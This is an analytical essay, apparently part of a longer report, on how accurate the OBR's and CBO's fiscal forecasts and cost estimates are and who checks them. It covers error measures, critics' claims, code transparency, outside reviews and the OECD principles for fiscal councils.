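Many of those stories concerned productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast of underlying productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. Over five years, that makes the economy about 1.5% smaller than it would otherwise have been, or £45 billion in an economy of £3 trillion. If the government collects 37 pence in tax from each pound of output, it loses about £17 billion a year, which is more than the headroom of about £10 billion Reeves had in the previous forecast.

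Higher inflation and wages made up for much of the loss, and the OBR found only a modest deterioration before new measures. The public did not know this while Reeves was preparing voters for tax rises. After the Budget, Hughes took the unusual step of telling the Treasury Committee how the forecast had changed from one round to the next. The OBR does not want to do this regularly, because it needs to revise drafts in private. But its non-executive members acknowledged that its silence before the Budget had left some misconceptions uncorrected.

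Some critics object to the OBR's role itself. Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that a rule based on a five-year forecast makes policy depend on a small and largely random difference between two huge totals. Every six months, he writes, the OBR finds either a "war chest" or a "black hole", and governments respond by restoring or cutting investment. He considers this a wasteful way to build. He also argues that fiscal policy has been worse since 2010.

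The last claim is weak evidence against the OBR, because a pandemic and an energy crisis hit the public finances in those years. His point about investment also applies less to the current main rule, which covers only day-to-day spending. But he is right about the noise. After the October 2026 forecast, *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise* (Alencar, 2026) reported a hole of £11 billion, which matches the fall in Healey's headroom, although Healey was still on course to meet his rule with £15 billion to spare.

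Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, blames chancellors for leaving themselves such thin margins. An illustrative calculation supports her. If forecast revisions average zero, with a standard deviation of £20 billion, a chancellor with £10 billion of headroom has a 31% chance that the next forecast will show a breach of the fiscal rule. With £26 billion of headroom, the chance falls to about 10%. The larger margin requires £16 billion in higher taxes or lower spending, which helps explain why chancellors choose the smaller one and then resent the forecaster.

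The government changed the law in 2025–26 so that the OBR had to assess whether it was meeting its fiscal rules once a year instead of twice, and the OBR's March 2026 forecast contained no formal verdict. In September, the Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position. It recommended adding a ten-year forecast, separate from the fiscal rules, so that governments could show the later benefits of investment. This forecast would be even more uncertain than the five-year one, but a chancellor would have less reason to fight over it because no borrowing limit would depend on it.

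## How accurate the forecasts have been

Legislators cannot check a forecast when they vote, but a year or more later they can compare it with what happened. CBO and the OBR both publish such comparisons for total revenue, spending and borrowing. The score of a single bill is much harder to check.

### Three measures of error

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome. Forecasters usually summarise a set of *n* errors, e₁ to eₙ, with three averages:

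mean error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ÷ n

mean absolute error = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) ÷ n

root mean square error = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) ÷ n]

The mean error shows bias, a tendency to forecast too high or too low. The mean absolute error is the average size of a miss, regardless of direction. The root mean square error gives extra weight to large misses because it squares each one, so a miss of 4 counts sixteen times as much as a miss of 1. CBO (2023) uses the root mean square error as the main measure of accuracy for its economic forecasts.

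CBO's recent budget forecasts show why one measure of accuracy is not enough. *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), a critical review by Open the Books, a group that campaigns for open spending records, lists the errors for each year. A plus sign means the forecast was too high.

| Fiscal year | Revenue error (% of revenue) | Deficit error (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −15 | +3.9 |
| 2022 | −10 | +0.8 |
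| 2023 | +11 | −3.9 |
| 2024 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 2025 | −6 | +0.7 |
| Mean error | −4.2 | +0.1 |
| Mean absolute error | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Root mean square error | 9.8 | 2.6 |

The deficit forecasts had almost no bias over these five years, because the overestimate for 2021 cancelled the underestimate for 2023. A member who looked only at the mean error would therefore not see how large the individual errors were. The forecasts missed by an average of 2.1% of GDP in either direction, and the 2023 deficit was $1.0 trillion larger than CBO had forecast.

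### CBO's record one year ahead

Open the Books also reports that CBO's revenue forecasts from 1983 to 2024 had an average absolute error of 6%, the same figure CBO (2026) gives in its latest evaluation. The figure is for the budget year, which usually begins a few months after CBO's spring forecast. It therefore measures accuracy about a year ahead, not the accuracy of the ten-year totals that Congress uses for most scores.

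The average absolute error was 3% for spending and 1.1% of GDP for the deficit. CBO overestimated revenue about as often as it underestimated it, but it overestimated spending about three-quarters of the time and the deficit about two-thirds of the time.

A 6% error sounds small, but the deficit is the gap between two much larger totals. If revenue is 17.5% of GDP and the deficit is 5.8%, the share that CRFB's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026) gives for 2025 and 2026, then:

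revenue error: 6% × 17.5% = 1.05% of GDP

share of the deficit: 1.05 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 18%

The dollar figures for 2025 give the same result. Six percent of that year's $5,235 billion in revenue is $314 billion, or 18% of the $1,782 billion deficit.

Some parts of the budget are much easier to forecast than others. CBO's average error is 1% for Social Security, because it already knows who most of next year's pensioners will be. The average error is 18% for corporate income tax, because profits swing with the economy. CBO's forecast for 2009, made before the worst of the financial crisis, overestimated corporate tax revenue by 119%.

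These figures also depend on what CBO counts as an error. Because the law requires it to assume that Congress will change nothing, CBO adjusts its old forecasts for laws passed later, using its own and JCT's estimates of their cost. If one of those estimates was wrong, the mistake is included in the forecast error. CBO doesn't adjust for most decisions by the president. It had forecast $76 billion in customs duties for 2025, and the government collected $195 billion after raising tariffs. Without customs duties, CBO's revenue error for that year falls from 6% to 4%.

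CBO underestimated 2025 revenue by $334 billion, partly because share prices rose far more than it had expected. It also underestimated spending by $121 billion, mainly on health care. These errors partly offset each other, so it overestimated the deficit by $214 billion.

CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* projected a deficit of $1.9 trillion for fiscal year 2026, and CBO has since put the outcome at $2.0 trillion. But the projection came out in February, more than four months into the fiscal year, which made the deficit easier to forecast.

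### Further ahead

Forecasts are less accurate for later years. According to CBO's *Accuracy of Projections*, the office overestimated revenue by an average of 1.2% for the budget year and 5.6%, or about 1% of GDP, for the sixth year. Yet in an earlier evaluation, CBO found that its sixth-year deficit forecasts were too low by an average of only 0.1% of GDP. If the two evaluations cover similar years, CBO must have overestimated spending by nearly as much as revenue.

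Interest rates probably explain part of this. CBO has often expected higher rates than the government ended up paying, which inflated its forecasts of interest costs. This happened to offset the revenue error, but it may not continue to do so.

The records of long-range forecasts also contain less evidence than they seem to. A five-year forecast made in 2015 and another made in 2016 share four years of the same economy, so a recession in those years throws off both. Four decades contain only about eight five-year periods that do not overlap, which is too few to distinguish a small bias from bad luck.

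### The White House and private forecasters

CBO's errors do not look large compared with those of other forecasters. The White House (2026) compared its own economic forecasts since 2002 with those of CBO and the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters. Each cell below gives the mean error, then the root mean square error, in percentage points.

| | White House | CBO | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
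| Economic growth, two years | +1.0 / 1.5 | +0.4 / 1.1 | +0.4 / 1.2 |
| Economic growth, six years | +1.3 / 1.5 | +0.9 / 1.2 | +0.8 / 1.1 |
| Inflation, two years | −0.1 / 1.1 | −0.4 / 1.0 | −0.2 / 0.9 |
| Inflation, six years | +0.1 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.4 | +0.2 / 0.5 |
| Short-term interest rate, six years | +1.8 / 2.0 | +1.8 / 2.1 | +1.9 / 2.2 |

(The White House labelled its six-year growth figures as consumer prices, apparently by mistake, since they appear under the heading for growth.)

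CBO did about as well as the private forecasters on every measure. The White House was clearly more optimistic about growth, partly because it assumes that Congress will enact the president's proposals. In forecasts six years ahead, all three overestimated short-term interest rates by nearly two percentage points, so CBO's independence did not help it there.

Optimistic growth forecasts make a large difference to budget projections. The White House now expects growth to average 3.0% a year from 2026 to 2036, while the CBO figures it cites are mostly 1.8%. The White House estimates that growth one percentage point lower in every year would add $4.3 trillion to deficits over the period.

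The deficit forecasts are harder to compare. The White House reports an average absolute error of 1.8% of GDP for the budget year since 1985, rising to 3.9% four years later. CBO's average error of 1.1% looks much better, but CBO has removed the effects of later laws, while the White House's forecasts include proposals that Congress never passed. In a December 2024 evaluation, CBO compared the two offices over years with comparable projections and found similar near-term errors.

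A footnote in the White House document claims that CBO's deficit forecasts have been too low on average, but CBO's evaluations find that they have tended to be too high. These findings could both be true if they treat later laws differently. Congress often passes laws that widen the deficit, so a forecast that assumes no new laws will tend to be too low unless someone later adjusts it for those laws.

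### The OBR and productivity

Productivity has been the OBR's most persistent forecasting problem. After the financial crisis, it repeatedly expected growth in output per hour to return to close to its earlier rate of about 2% a year, but growth stayed far below that. The OBR made large cuts to its productivity forecast in November 2017 and November 2025.

If a forecaster expects productivity to grow by 2% a year and it grows by 0.5%, then after five years it is 7% lower than forecast:

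1.005⁵ ÷ 1.02⁵ = 0.93

Errors that always go in the same direction are more serious than random errors of the same size, because they don't cancel out over the years. But expecting some recovery in the early 2010s was reasonable. Many other economists expected one too, and an independent office had no better way of knowing that it would not come.

George Osborne created the OBR partly because he thought Treasury forecasts had been too optimistic about borrowing. A fair test of whether the OBR has done better would have to allow for the different shocks each forecaster faced. The Treasury's last years in charge included the financial crisis, and the OBR's record includes the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis, so differences in their average errors would mostly reflect those events. The test would also have to separate forecasting mistakes from the effects of policy changes, such as chancellors'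 repeated cancellations of planned fuel duty rises. The best argument for the OBR is that its forecasters do not have to defend the government's plans, but a lower average error would be hard to attribute to that alone.

### Why single scores can rarely be graded

A good record on total revenue and spending is little evidence that the score of a particular bill is accurate. If CBO expected a new programme to cost $20 billion a year and it cost $30 billion, the $10 billion error would be a third of the actual cost but only 0.14% of the $7.0 trillion that the government spent in 2025. CBO's average error on total spending is about twenty times that $10 billion. Most scores could be badly wrong without visibly affecting the totals.

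Analysts can track the programme itself, but they still need to know what would have happened without the law. Politicians often ignore that question. In August 2026 CBO raised its estimate of non-tariff revenue by $50 billion, and the House Budget Committee's *New CBO Report Highlights Revenue Gains from One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026) attributed the increase to the previous year's tax cuts. The increase was about 1% of non-tariff revenue, and a strong stock market or a run of good profits could easily produce that much.

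Sometimes the outcome used to check a forecast is itself an estimate. CBO expected the 2025 law to reduce the recorded cost of student loans by $23 billion more than the reduction the administration entered in the accounts. But the government records the cost of a loan by predicting decades of repayments, so the $23 billion is the difference between two forecasts. We won't know which was closer until we see how much borrowers repay.

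Medicare's drug benefit is the best-known case of a score that proved too high. Congress created the benefit in 2003, and over its first decade it cost much less than CBO had predicted. Fewer people enrolled than expected, and drug spending slowed as patents expired and patients switched to cheaper generics. Supporters of the law credit competition among the private insurers that run the benefit, which would mean CBO misjudged the policy. The total cost alone doesn't show whether they are right, because generics might have held costs down under almost any design. In that case, CBO misjudged the drug market, and its view of competition may have been sound.

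By contrast, the first estimate for the 2022 electric car tax credits was too low. NTUF's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO’s Estimates*, from a foundation that campaigns for lower taxes, compares an original estimate of $14 billion over ten years with later ones of about $200 billion from CBO and $400 billion from the Penn Wharton Budget Model. Part of the increase came from a Treasury decision that let leased cars qualify more easily, but that decision alone is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold increase. The law had also removed the limit on qualifying cars per manufacturer, so the cost depended heavily on sales, and the first estimate allowed for far too little sales growth.

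Nobody can know what the credits would have cost over the full ten years, because Congress ended them early in the 2025 law. Spending up to that point can show that the first estimate was too low, but not whether $200 billion was right.

Bills that Congress rejects, such as Clinton's health plan and most of the bills that CBO scores each year, never produce an outcome. This also distorts the record of the bills that pass. Suppose many bills would each cost $100 billion, and CBO's estimates are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of $20 billion. If Congress passes only the bills scored at $100 billion or less, the resulting laws will cost an average of $16 billion more than their scores. An unbiased scorekeeper would seem to underestimate the cost of new laws, because the bills it overestimated did not pass. This effect is far too small to explain the car credits,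 but it should make readers cautious about lists of laws that cost more than expected.

### The critics' comparisons

Open the Books accepts that CBO's routine forecasts are generally reliable and focuses on major laws such as the Affordable Care Act. CBO expected that law's insurance provisions to cost $788 billion from 2010 to 2019. In 2012 it estimated $1.76 trillion for 2012 to 2022, which Open the Books calls a 123% increase.

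The main provisions started in 2014, so the first period contains six years of full operation and the second contains nine. Open the Books mentions the difference but still reports the increase as a "trillion-dollar miss". The two figures also measure different things. The $788 billion is a net cost, after penalties and other offsetting revenue, while the $1.76 trillion is gross. CBO's net figure for the later period was about $1.25 trillion. Dividing each net cost by the years of full operation gives:

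2010 estimate: $788 billion ÷ 6 = $131 billion a year

2012 estimate: $1,250 billion ÷ 9 = $139 billion a year

The increase is about 6%, and rising health costs could explain all of it. Almost none of the 123% remains, though this is only a rough check because the programmes took time to grow.

The record on spending is more mixed. In 2014 CBO expected the subsidies for marketplace insurance, with a smaller related programme, to cost nearly $1 trillion over the following decade. They cost $694 billion, mainly because enrolment in most years was only about half of what CBO had predicted. The expansion of Medicaid cost $873 billion, compared with a forecast of $802 billion. Together they cost roughly 13% less than forecast. CBO made two large mistakes about who would get insurance and where, but these partly cancelled out in the total.

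Those forecasts also date from 2014, so they do not test the score that Congress had in 2010, which assumed that every state would expand Medicaid. NTUF notes that CBO predicted 16 million new enrollees by 2019, and that 15 million had enrolled by then although only about three-fifths of the states had expanded. This suggests that CBO substantially underestimated enrolment per state. But the Supreme Court made expansion optional in 2012, so the law that CBO scored never fully took effect.

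Some of the other comparisons have simpler flaws. Open the Books compares the $109 billion cost of the larger child tax credit enacted in 2021 with a $185 billion estimate for extending it. Those figures are for two different policies, so CBO could have been right about both. The comparison for the 2009 stimulus law is fairer because it covers the same years throughout. CBO first estimated that the law would cost $787 billion, and by 2015 its estimate had risen to nearly $840 billion, about 7% more. Within that total, the estimate for a $25 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits rose by 63%.

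Open the Books contrasts a predicted deficit reduction of $238 billion from the entire 2022 climate and health law with a later figure, an increase of $300 billion. It gives the later period as 2024 to 2044, probably a misprint for 2034, but neither period matches the original ten years. The energy credits did cost far more than CBO and JCT expected, but because the two figures cover different years, the $538 billion gap between them does not measure the forecasting error.

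Open the Books also alleges that CBO underestimates the cost of Democratic initiatives. All four of its case studies are laws signed by Democratic presidents, so they cannot show that CBO treated Republican laws differently. CBO overestimated the cost of the drug benefit, which a Republican president signed. That is consistent with the allegation, but CBO also overestimated the cost of the marketplace subsidies, which a Democratic president signed. Testing for party bias would require choosing the laws by a fixed rule before looking at the errors.

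RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) makes the broader complaint that CBO's forecasts are "almost always wrong", which is true of any single-number forecast. The article lists several years in which CBO underestimated revenue but omits 2023, when CBO overestimated it by 11%. CBO did underestimate revenue in four of the last five years. But if errors in either direction were equally likely, at least four underestimates in five years would happen 19% of the time, so this record is weak evidence of a new bias.

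### Proposals for mandatory look-backs

Representative Andy Barr, a Republican, has introduced H.R. 2666, which would require CBO to compare the actual effects of major laws with its estimates. If the two differed by more than 10%, CBO would have to notify Congress and explain why. Federal agencies would have to supply the data. NTUF supports the bill but concedes that the reviews could be difficult.

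A large share of major laws would cross the 10% threshold. CBO's average error in forecasting corporate tax is 18% one year ahead, so a good score of a corporate tax cut could miss by more than 10% because profits changed. The explanation could still be useful, but if CBO published only a headline error, members would learn little and opponents of each law would have a new figure to misuse.

A better review would separate forecast errors by cause. For the car credits, CBO could have recorded in 2022 how many cars it expected to qualify, the average credit, and the rules it expected the Treasury to write. Reviewers could later compare each assumption with tax records. The comparison would not show what would have happened without the law, but it would catch some of the most expensive mistakes while Congress could still respond. These reviews would take staff time away from new estimates, so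 Congress would have to pay for the extra work or accept slower scores.

CBO already publishes the data behind its evaluations of its whole-budget forecasts, so an outsider with a spreadsheet can recalculate the averages without tax records or a model of the economy. That is a much stronger basis for trust than CBO's word, but it justifies only limited trust. Readers can treat the baseline as about as good as a private forecast and expect next year's revenue to differ from it by several percent.

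The same record is only indirect evidence of how accurate an individual score is. The analysts who estimate a bill use much of the same data and expertise as those who forecast the programme, which is some reason for confidence, particularly when the bill adjusts a programme that has run for years. The record is a poor guide to the score of a new subsidy with no cap, as the car credits showed. A member who trusts such a score has to rely mostly on the quality of the reasoning behind it and on other people having examined that reasoning before the vote.

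## Who checks the work on legislators' behalf

A legislator who cannot audit an estimate can still rely on others to look for mistakes and publish any they find. This works only if the checkers can see enough of the work, have the skill to judge it, gain something by objecting, and do not all want the same answer.

Checkers' access to records can matter as much as their effort. The first investigation into the OBR's early release in November 2025 missed nearly all the downloads because the investigators did not have a subcontractor's records.

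Many people have a motive to check the score of a big bill. According to *Broken Budgeting* (Sarin 2026), official scores largely determine which policies succeed. A company that stands to lose billions from a bill therefore has good reason to pay someone to find a flaw in the estimate. But the same company would probably keep quiet about a mistake that helped it. If a score makes a tax cut look too cheap, the tax cut's supporters may notice and say nothing. A lack of complaints is therefore reassuring only if people on both sides had the chance to look.

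Extra checkers add little if they all think alike. Suppose five outside groups each have a 30% chance of noticing a certain error. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

If all five learned the same methods and would miss the same things, the chance is still 30%.

### The code that CBO publishes

CBO posts some of its computer code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Its internal rules encourage but do not require managers to do this. The office had posted four models by 2023 and six by late 2025, according to *How to Reform the CBO and JCT*, an essay in a newsletter series that criticises both offices. Swagel told the House Budget Committee in November 2025 that the tax law had kept his staff busy, and promised more models in 2026.

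CBO released ten models between 17 and 24 February 2026. By March it had 24 repositories (collections of code and files), and it reported 25 in its April 2026 transparency report. Some are minor. One model projects what the government will collect from companies that settle sanctions cases, and several repositories only prepare health data for other uses.

The most useful release is probably the tariff model, which CBO used for its February 2026 outlook. An economist who thinks imports will fall faster than CBO assumes can now look up the assumption and try another. The Yale Budget Lab, a university research group, has already used an older release, CBO's code for taxes on investment income, to develop its own open model of tax changes.

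The same newsletter's *A Good Start* credits CBO for the 2026 releases but notes that they cover only parts of the process. Outsiders still cannot trace an estimate from those parts to the final score. For example, CBO has posted the model that forecasts private insurance premiums, but the new or updated code it lists does not include the larger simulation model that uses those forecasts. Someone who doubted the $69.8 billion saving from section 71301 could therefore examine the premium forecast, but not the forecast of how many immigrants would have enrolled, which depended more on judgement.

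### Why outsiders cannot reproduce a major score

The biggest gap is at JCT. *A Good Start* calls it a "black box", although its revenue estimates determine much of the estimated cost of any tax bill. *Checking the Scorekeepers*, the introduction to the series, adds that JCT runs three models for a dynamic estimate and then decides how to blend the results. Outsiders cannot test how much the estimate depends on the blend.

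The Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas, complains that neither office reveals enough about the elasticity of taxable income. This measures how much less income people report when they keep less of each extra dollar. Suppose people have $1 trillion of income in the top tax bracket, and Congress raises the top rate from 37% to 40%. They now keep 60 cents of each extra dollar instead of 63, or 4.8% less. If the elasticity is 0.2, reported income falls by about 1%. If it is 0.6, reported income falls by about 2.9%. The extra revenue is then:

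elasticity of 0.2: 40% × $990 billion − 37% × $1,000 billion = $26 billion

elasticity of 0.6: 40% × $971 billion − 37% × $1,000 billion = $18 billion

Both values are within the range that economists have found. An outsider who gets $18 billion when JCT gets $26 billion needs to know the elasticity JCT used to see whether the difference comes from assumptions about people's behaviour or from something else.

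The CBO Show Your Work Act, a bill introduced regularly since 2017, would make CBO publish its models and the routines that prepare its data. The critics want Congress to pass it and extend it to JCT. They argue in *How to Reform the CBO and JCT* that major economics journals already require authors to supply the material needed to reproduce their results. But an academic can spend months preparing one paper's files, while CBO may have days to score a bill.

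CBO replies that staff who prepare code for the public have less time for Congress. It has no team dedicated to transparency, but nearly everyone spends some time on it. In his *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*, Swagel asks to add 17 people in 2027, one of whom would work on making cost estimates more responsive and transparent. The critics suggest starting with regular reports and with bills that change the budget by perhaps 0.1% of GDP, or about $30 billion a year. That seems reasonable, and it would spare CBO from documenting most of its 975 annual estimates.

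Confidential records are harder because CBO cannot publish some models even without the data. Users could work backwards from its published projections to the protected inputs. The critics want CBO to release summary statistics instead, such as averages, standard deviations and correlations, so that outsiders could build an artificial dataset and run the code on it.

This would show whether the code works, but it might not reproduce the score. For example, one town might have five people who earn nothing and five who earn $200,000, while another has eight who earn $50,000 and two who earn $300,000. The average income and the standard deviation are both $100,000 in each town. A tax on income above $200,000 would raise nothing in the first town but would apply to $200,000 of income in the second.

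CBO suggests that Congress could give independent researchers their own legal access to restricted data, including tax records. This would help more than releasing summary statistics, because the researchers could run the models on the real data and report what they found without publishing anyone's tax return. Congress would have to choose the researchers, and each party would want some it trusted.

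Published code would not remove the need for judgement either. *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026), CBO's paper on the 2025 law, describes how analysts identified how each provision would affect the economy and turned those effects into inputs for the models. Reproducing the result would require those inputs as well as the code, and a successful reproduction would not show that CBO had chosen the inputs well. Most of the value of publishing the inputs is that critics could see exactly which ones to dispute.

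Some people worry that lawmakers would use published models to write bills that score well but work badly. The critics answer that committees already do this with repeated preliminary estimates. Open models would give other members the same advantage. The risk is greater when a model has a flaw, because drafters could find and exploit it before CBO fixed it. On balance, the case for publishing major models is stronger, since opponents of a bill could find the same flaw.

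### When CBO loses access

CBO itself sometimes cannot get the data it needs, such as the incomes of student borrowers. In the summer of 2024, the Department of Education began getting some of these data directly from the Internal Revenue Service, which made them federal tax information. Section 6103 of the tax code protects such information, and CBO had no legal right to receive it for this purpose. Swagel told Congress in March 2026 that, starting that spring, losing these data would significantly weaken CBO's analysis of student loans and of Pell grants, which help students from poorer families pay for college.

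CBO already receives other tax information and follows the tax authority's security rules, so the obstacle is the wording of the law, which Congress could amend. Until it does, CBO must estimate how borrowers' incomes affect repayments without the best evidence, and outside reviewers cannot make up for the missing evidence by checking CBO's code.

Agencies also have reason to care about CBO's security. In autumn 2025 CBO learned that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of its emails. It expects to commit more than $7.1 million to cybersecurity in 2026, nearly a tenth of its budget.

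### Advisers and rival modellers

CBO's advisers can examine some methods before Congress votes. In June 2025, while the Senate was considering the tax bill, CBO presented its dynamic analysis of the bill's food assistance changes to its Panel of Economic Advisers. Outside experts also comment on drafts of many reports. Both groups have the skill to find mistakes, but CBO chooses them and their criticism usually stays private.

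The HEALTH Panel Act would change this for health estimates. In *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers*, a statement for the November 2025 hearing, Brady explains that the bill would create a panel of 15 advisers. The chairs and senior minority members of the two Budget Committees would choose 12 of them, and CBO's director would choose the other three. The panel would report to Congress, and CBO would have to explain how it had used the advice. Members of both parties would then have advisers they had picked. Some might just argue for their party's preferred score, but they would have to do it in a report that others could answer. A panel that met once a year could review methods, but not the score of a bill due for a vote the next week.

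Rival modellers can publish their own estimates. The Penn Wharton Budget Model is at a university, while the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center and the Tax Foundation are think tanks, with the Tax Foundation more sympathetic to lower taxes. During the 2025 debate, James Capretta of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compared estimates like theirs with those of CBO and JCT. Econbrowser's *First thing we do, let’s kill all the beancounters” Part 3* cites his comparison to defend CBO.

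Agreement among these groups is less reassuring than it looks, because many of their economists use similar data, read the same research, and often have similar training. In *Happy Birthday, CBO! You're A Great Role Model!*, Burman counts 18 people who worked at both the Tax Policy Center and CBO, including five former CBO directors. Their CBO experience suggests skill, but it also makes them more likely to share CBO's blind spots. A similar estimate from a group with different methods and political sympathies is better evidence that the original estimate is sound.

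Most bills never get a second estimate. CBO says comparisons with other organisations' cost estimates are rare, mainly because few organisations study federal costs. Several teams model a large tax bill, but a bill on rail safety or mineral royalties may attract none. A member who votes on a minor bill therefore relies almost entirely on CBO's own reviewers.

### What eight members asked CBO

After the November 2025 hearing, eight members of the House Budget Committee, all Republicans, sent CBO 33 written questions.

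About two-thirds of the questions were about what CBO publishes, how it works and what tools it might build. Lloyd Smucker asked why CBO did not release the code for its baselines and major scores. Glenn Grothman asked whether independent researchers would be able to replicate its results. Most members could not use the code themselves, so it made sense to ask CBO to share it with people who could.

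Only Andrew Clyde compared an old estimate with results. CBO had expected extra money for tax enforcement to bring in $7.1 billion by the end of September 2024, but Clyde said the government had collected only $1.3 billion. CBO answered that the smaller figure covered specific initiatives, such as pursuing rich people who had not filed tax returns, and that the Internal Revenue Service had not tracked all the revenue from the new money. CBO had already lowered its forecast because the agency was slow to hire auditors. The discrepancy was worth explaining, but without better records neither Clyde nor CBO could say how large the error was.

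Smucker also found a weakness in a CBO model without seeing any code. He pointed out that researchers discover many uses for a drug after regulators first approve it, and asked whether CBO's projections allowed for this. CBO admitted that it had not had the resources to include these discoveries, so its estimates of how drug pricing laws affect innovation may miss some of the harm.

Swagel's testimony was about CBO's work on the 2025 tax law, but members asked very little in writing about the estimate for it, apart from Clyde's question about section 71301. Nobody asked about JCT's methods, how much lost Medicaid money states would replace, how far business tax breaks would raise investment, or how different answers would change the score.

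Some members may find CBO's tools for exploring its estimates hard to use. In a statement to the hearing, Couchman (2025) noted that its defence tool helps people who know how the armed forces operate but is less useful to other members. He suggested that the tool let users raise or lower the American military presence in a region such as Europe. That would be less precise, but more members could use it to ask an informed question.

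### Outside reviews of the OBR

British law requires the OBR's non-executive members to appoint an outside reviewer at least once every five years. The reviewer assesses the institution and its methods as a whole, a broader task than auditing one forecast.

The first reviewer was Kevin Page, a former head of Canada's parliamentary budget office. In *External review of the Office for Budget Responsibility*, Page (2014) found that the OBR had fulfilled its core duties and reduced perceptions of bias. The Labour opposition wanted the OBR to check the cost of party manifestos. Page opposed this and advised caution about giving the OBR new duties, according to Chu in *OBR should not audit party manifestos, says independent reviewer*.

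The Chancellor ordered another review in 2015 and chose Dave Ramsden, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, to carry it out. Ramsden recommended ways to broaden the OBR's scrutiny of how the government managed the public finances. But he had helped to create the OBR, and at a hearing that October the chairman of the Treasury Committee suggested to him that it was "your baby". The committee later concluded that his review was not independent, according to Wired-Gov's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report*.

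The government may correct facts in a draft OBR forecast, but the MPs also found from December 2014 correspondence that Treasury officials had asked for other changes. Civil Service World's *Treasury criticised by MPs* reports that the committee traced requests to Danny Alexander, then a senior Treasury minister. The OBR accepted some of the changes, although the committee found that they made no material difference. The episode shows why it matters who does the checking, since MPs from several parties had less reason than a Treasury official to overlook the Treasury's behaviour.

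The OECD carried out the next statutory review and published it in September 2020. Its team included people who had worked at CBO and at Slovakia's fiscal council, and an expert from the Institute for Government, a British think tank. According to Nicol's *OECD Review UK Office for Budget Responsibility*, the team consulted the government, Parliament, the Bank of England, independent economists, journalists and the investment firm BlackRock. It found that the OBR had reduced bias in official forecasts and made the budget more transparent. Consulting investors and journalists was sensible, since they use the forecasts and do not answer to the Treasury.

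Laura van Geest, who used to run the Dutch forecasting office, led the third statutory review of the OBR, published in February 2025. She made 11 recommendations on its independence, infrastructure and impact. OBR's *External reviews* says the OBR had carried out the recommendations on independence by July and was still working on the others. Van Geest told the Treasury Committee in May 2026 that she had advised the OBR to give more prominence to uncertainty, alternative scenarios and the long-term state of the public finances. She had also tested the idea of costing manifestos and, like Page, advised against it. People feared it would make the OBR look partisan, and she thought another body could do the work, since Britain already has independent institutes that study the public finances.

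### An audit of CBO

CBO has no comparable schedule of outside reviews. Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, has asked for an external audit, and Swagel said he was willing to explore the idea. The audit Brady describes would examine CBO's technology, resources and working methods without criticising particular estimates. It would be closer to the British reviews than to a recalculation of a score.

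Such a review might still show whether CBO has good reasons for keeping so many models private, or which work it could drop to make time for publishing them. In their newsletter, the critics prefer a permanent ombudsman who would help CBO and JCT release their code, certify that they withheld only protected data, and eventually check important models. The ombudsman would learn more than a visiting reviewer and could press for changes every year.

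Under either arrangement, how the auditor is chosen matters as much as what the auditor does. If the majority party alone made the choice, the minority would have little reason to believe a report that criticised CBO. Congress could require the majority and minority leaders of both Budget Committees to agree on a candidate, though that might take a long time. Congress would also have to give the auditor access to the confidential tax records needed to reproduce many of the estimates that most need checking.

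## The OECD principles and the record of fiscal councils elsewhere

In February 2014 the OECD adopted a standard for judging fiscal councils, after more than two years of discussion that included the heads of existing councils. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014) sets out 22 principles under nine headings. By 2021 the OECD had used them to review eight national bodies, including the OBR.

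The Recommendation is not binding. In it, the OECD asks countries that have a fiscal council, or are considering one, to take the principles into account. The OECD does not urge every country to create one, and it accepts that other arrangements may serve some countries equally well. Still, 29 of its 38 members have created one, according to its *Independent fiscal institutions*.

The OECD gives reasons for only some of the principles, so much of the right-hand column below is inferred from how governments have treated these bodies.

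| Heading (number of principles) | Rule | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Local ownership (2) | Parties broadly support the body, and its design fits the country | A new majority abolishes a body that only its rivals wanted |
| Independence and non-partisanship (6) | Leaders and staff get their jobs on merit, and the law fixes leaders' terms and the grounds for dismissal | The government installs an ally or sacks a critic |
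| Mandate (3) | The law lists the body's tasks and lets it start its own studies | Ministers keep it away from awkward subjects |
| Resources (1) | Funding matches the tasks, ideally for several years ahead | Ministers cut the budget after a critical report |
| Relationship with the legislature (2) | Analysis arrives in time for debate, and the law defines who may ask for it | Members vote without the analysis, or one party monopolises the staff |
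| Access to information (2) | The law guarantees full and timely access and spells out any exceptions | Ministries withhold the data |
| Transparency (4) | The body publishes its reports, data and methods in its own name, on dates fixed in advance | Readers suspect hidden assumptions or convenient timing |
| Communications (1) | The body builds links with the media and the public | The government ignores it at no cost |
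| External evaluation (1) | Outside experts review the work | Mistakes and bad habits persist |

CBO falls short of at least one of these principles, since either chamber of Congress can remove its director without giving a reason. Both parties came to accept its estimates anyway, so a body can evidently earn trust without meeting all of them.

The principles are most useful to people drafting a law. The OECD's *Northern Ireland Fiscal Council Bill*, a submission to the Northern Ireland Assembly, compared the bill with 21 of the principles and found it well aligned with 10, partly aligned with 4 and poorly aligned with 7. The bill was strong on access to information, publication and outside review. But it let the Department of Finance appoint the council's members without a test of merit, approve its employment terms and include its costs in the department's budget. A department that disliked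 the council's reports could therefore have legally used appointments, employment terms and funding to put pressure on the council.

### The 2022 review and the independence index

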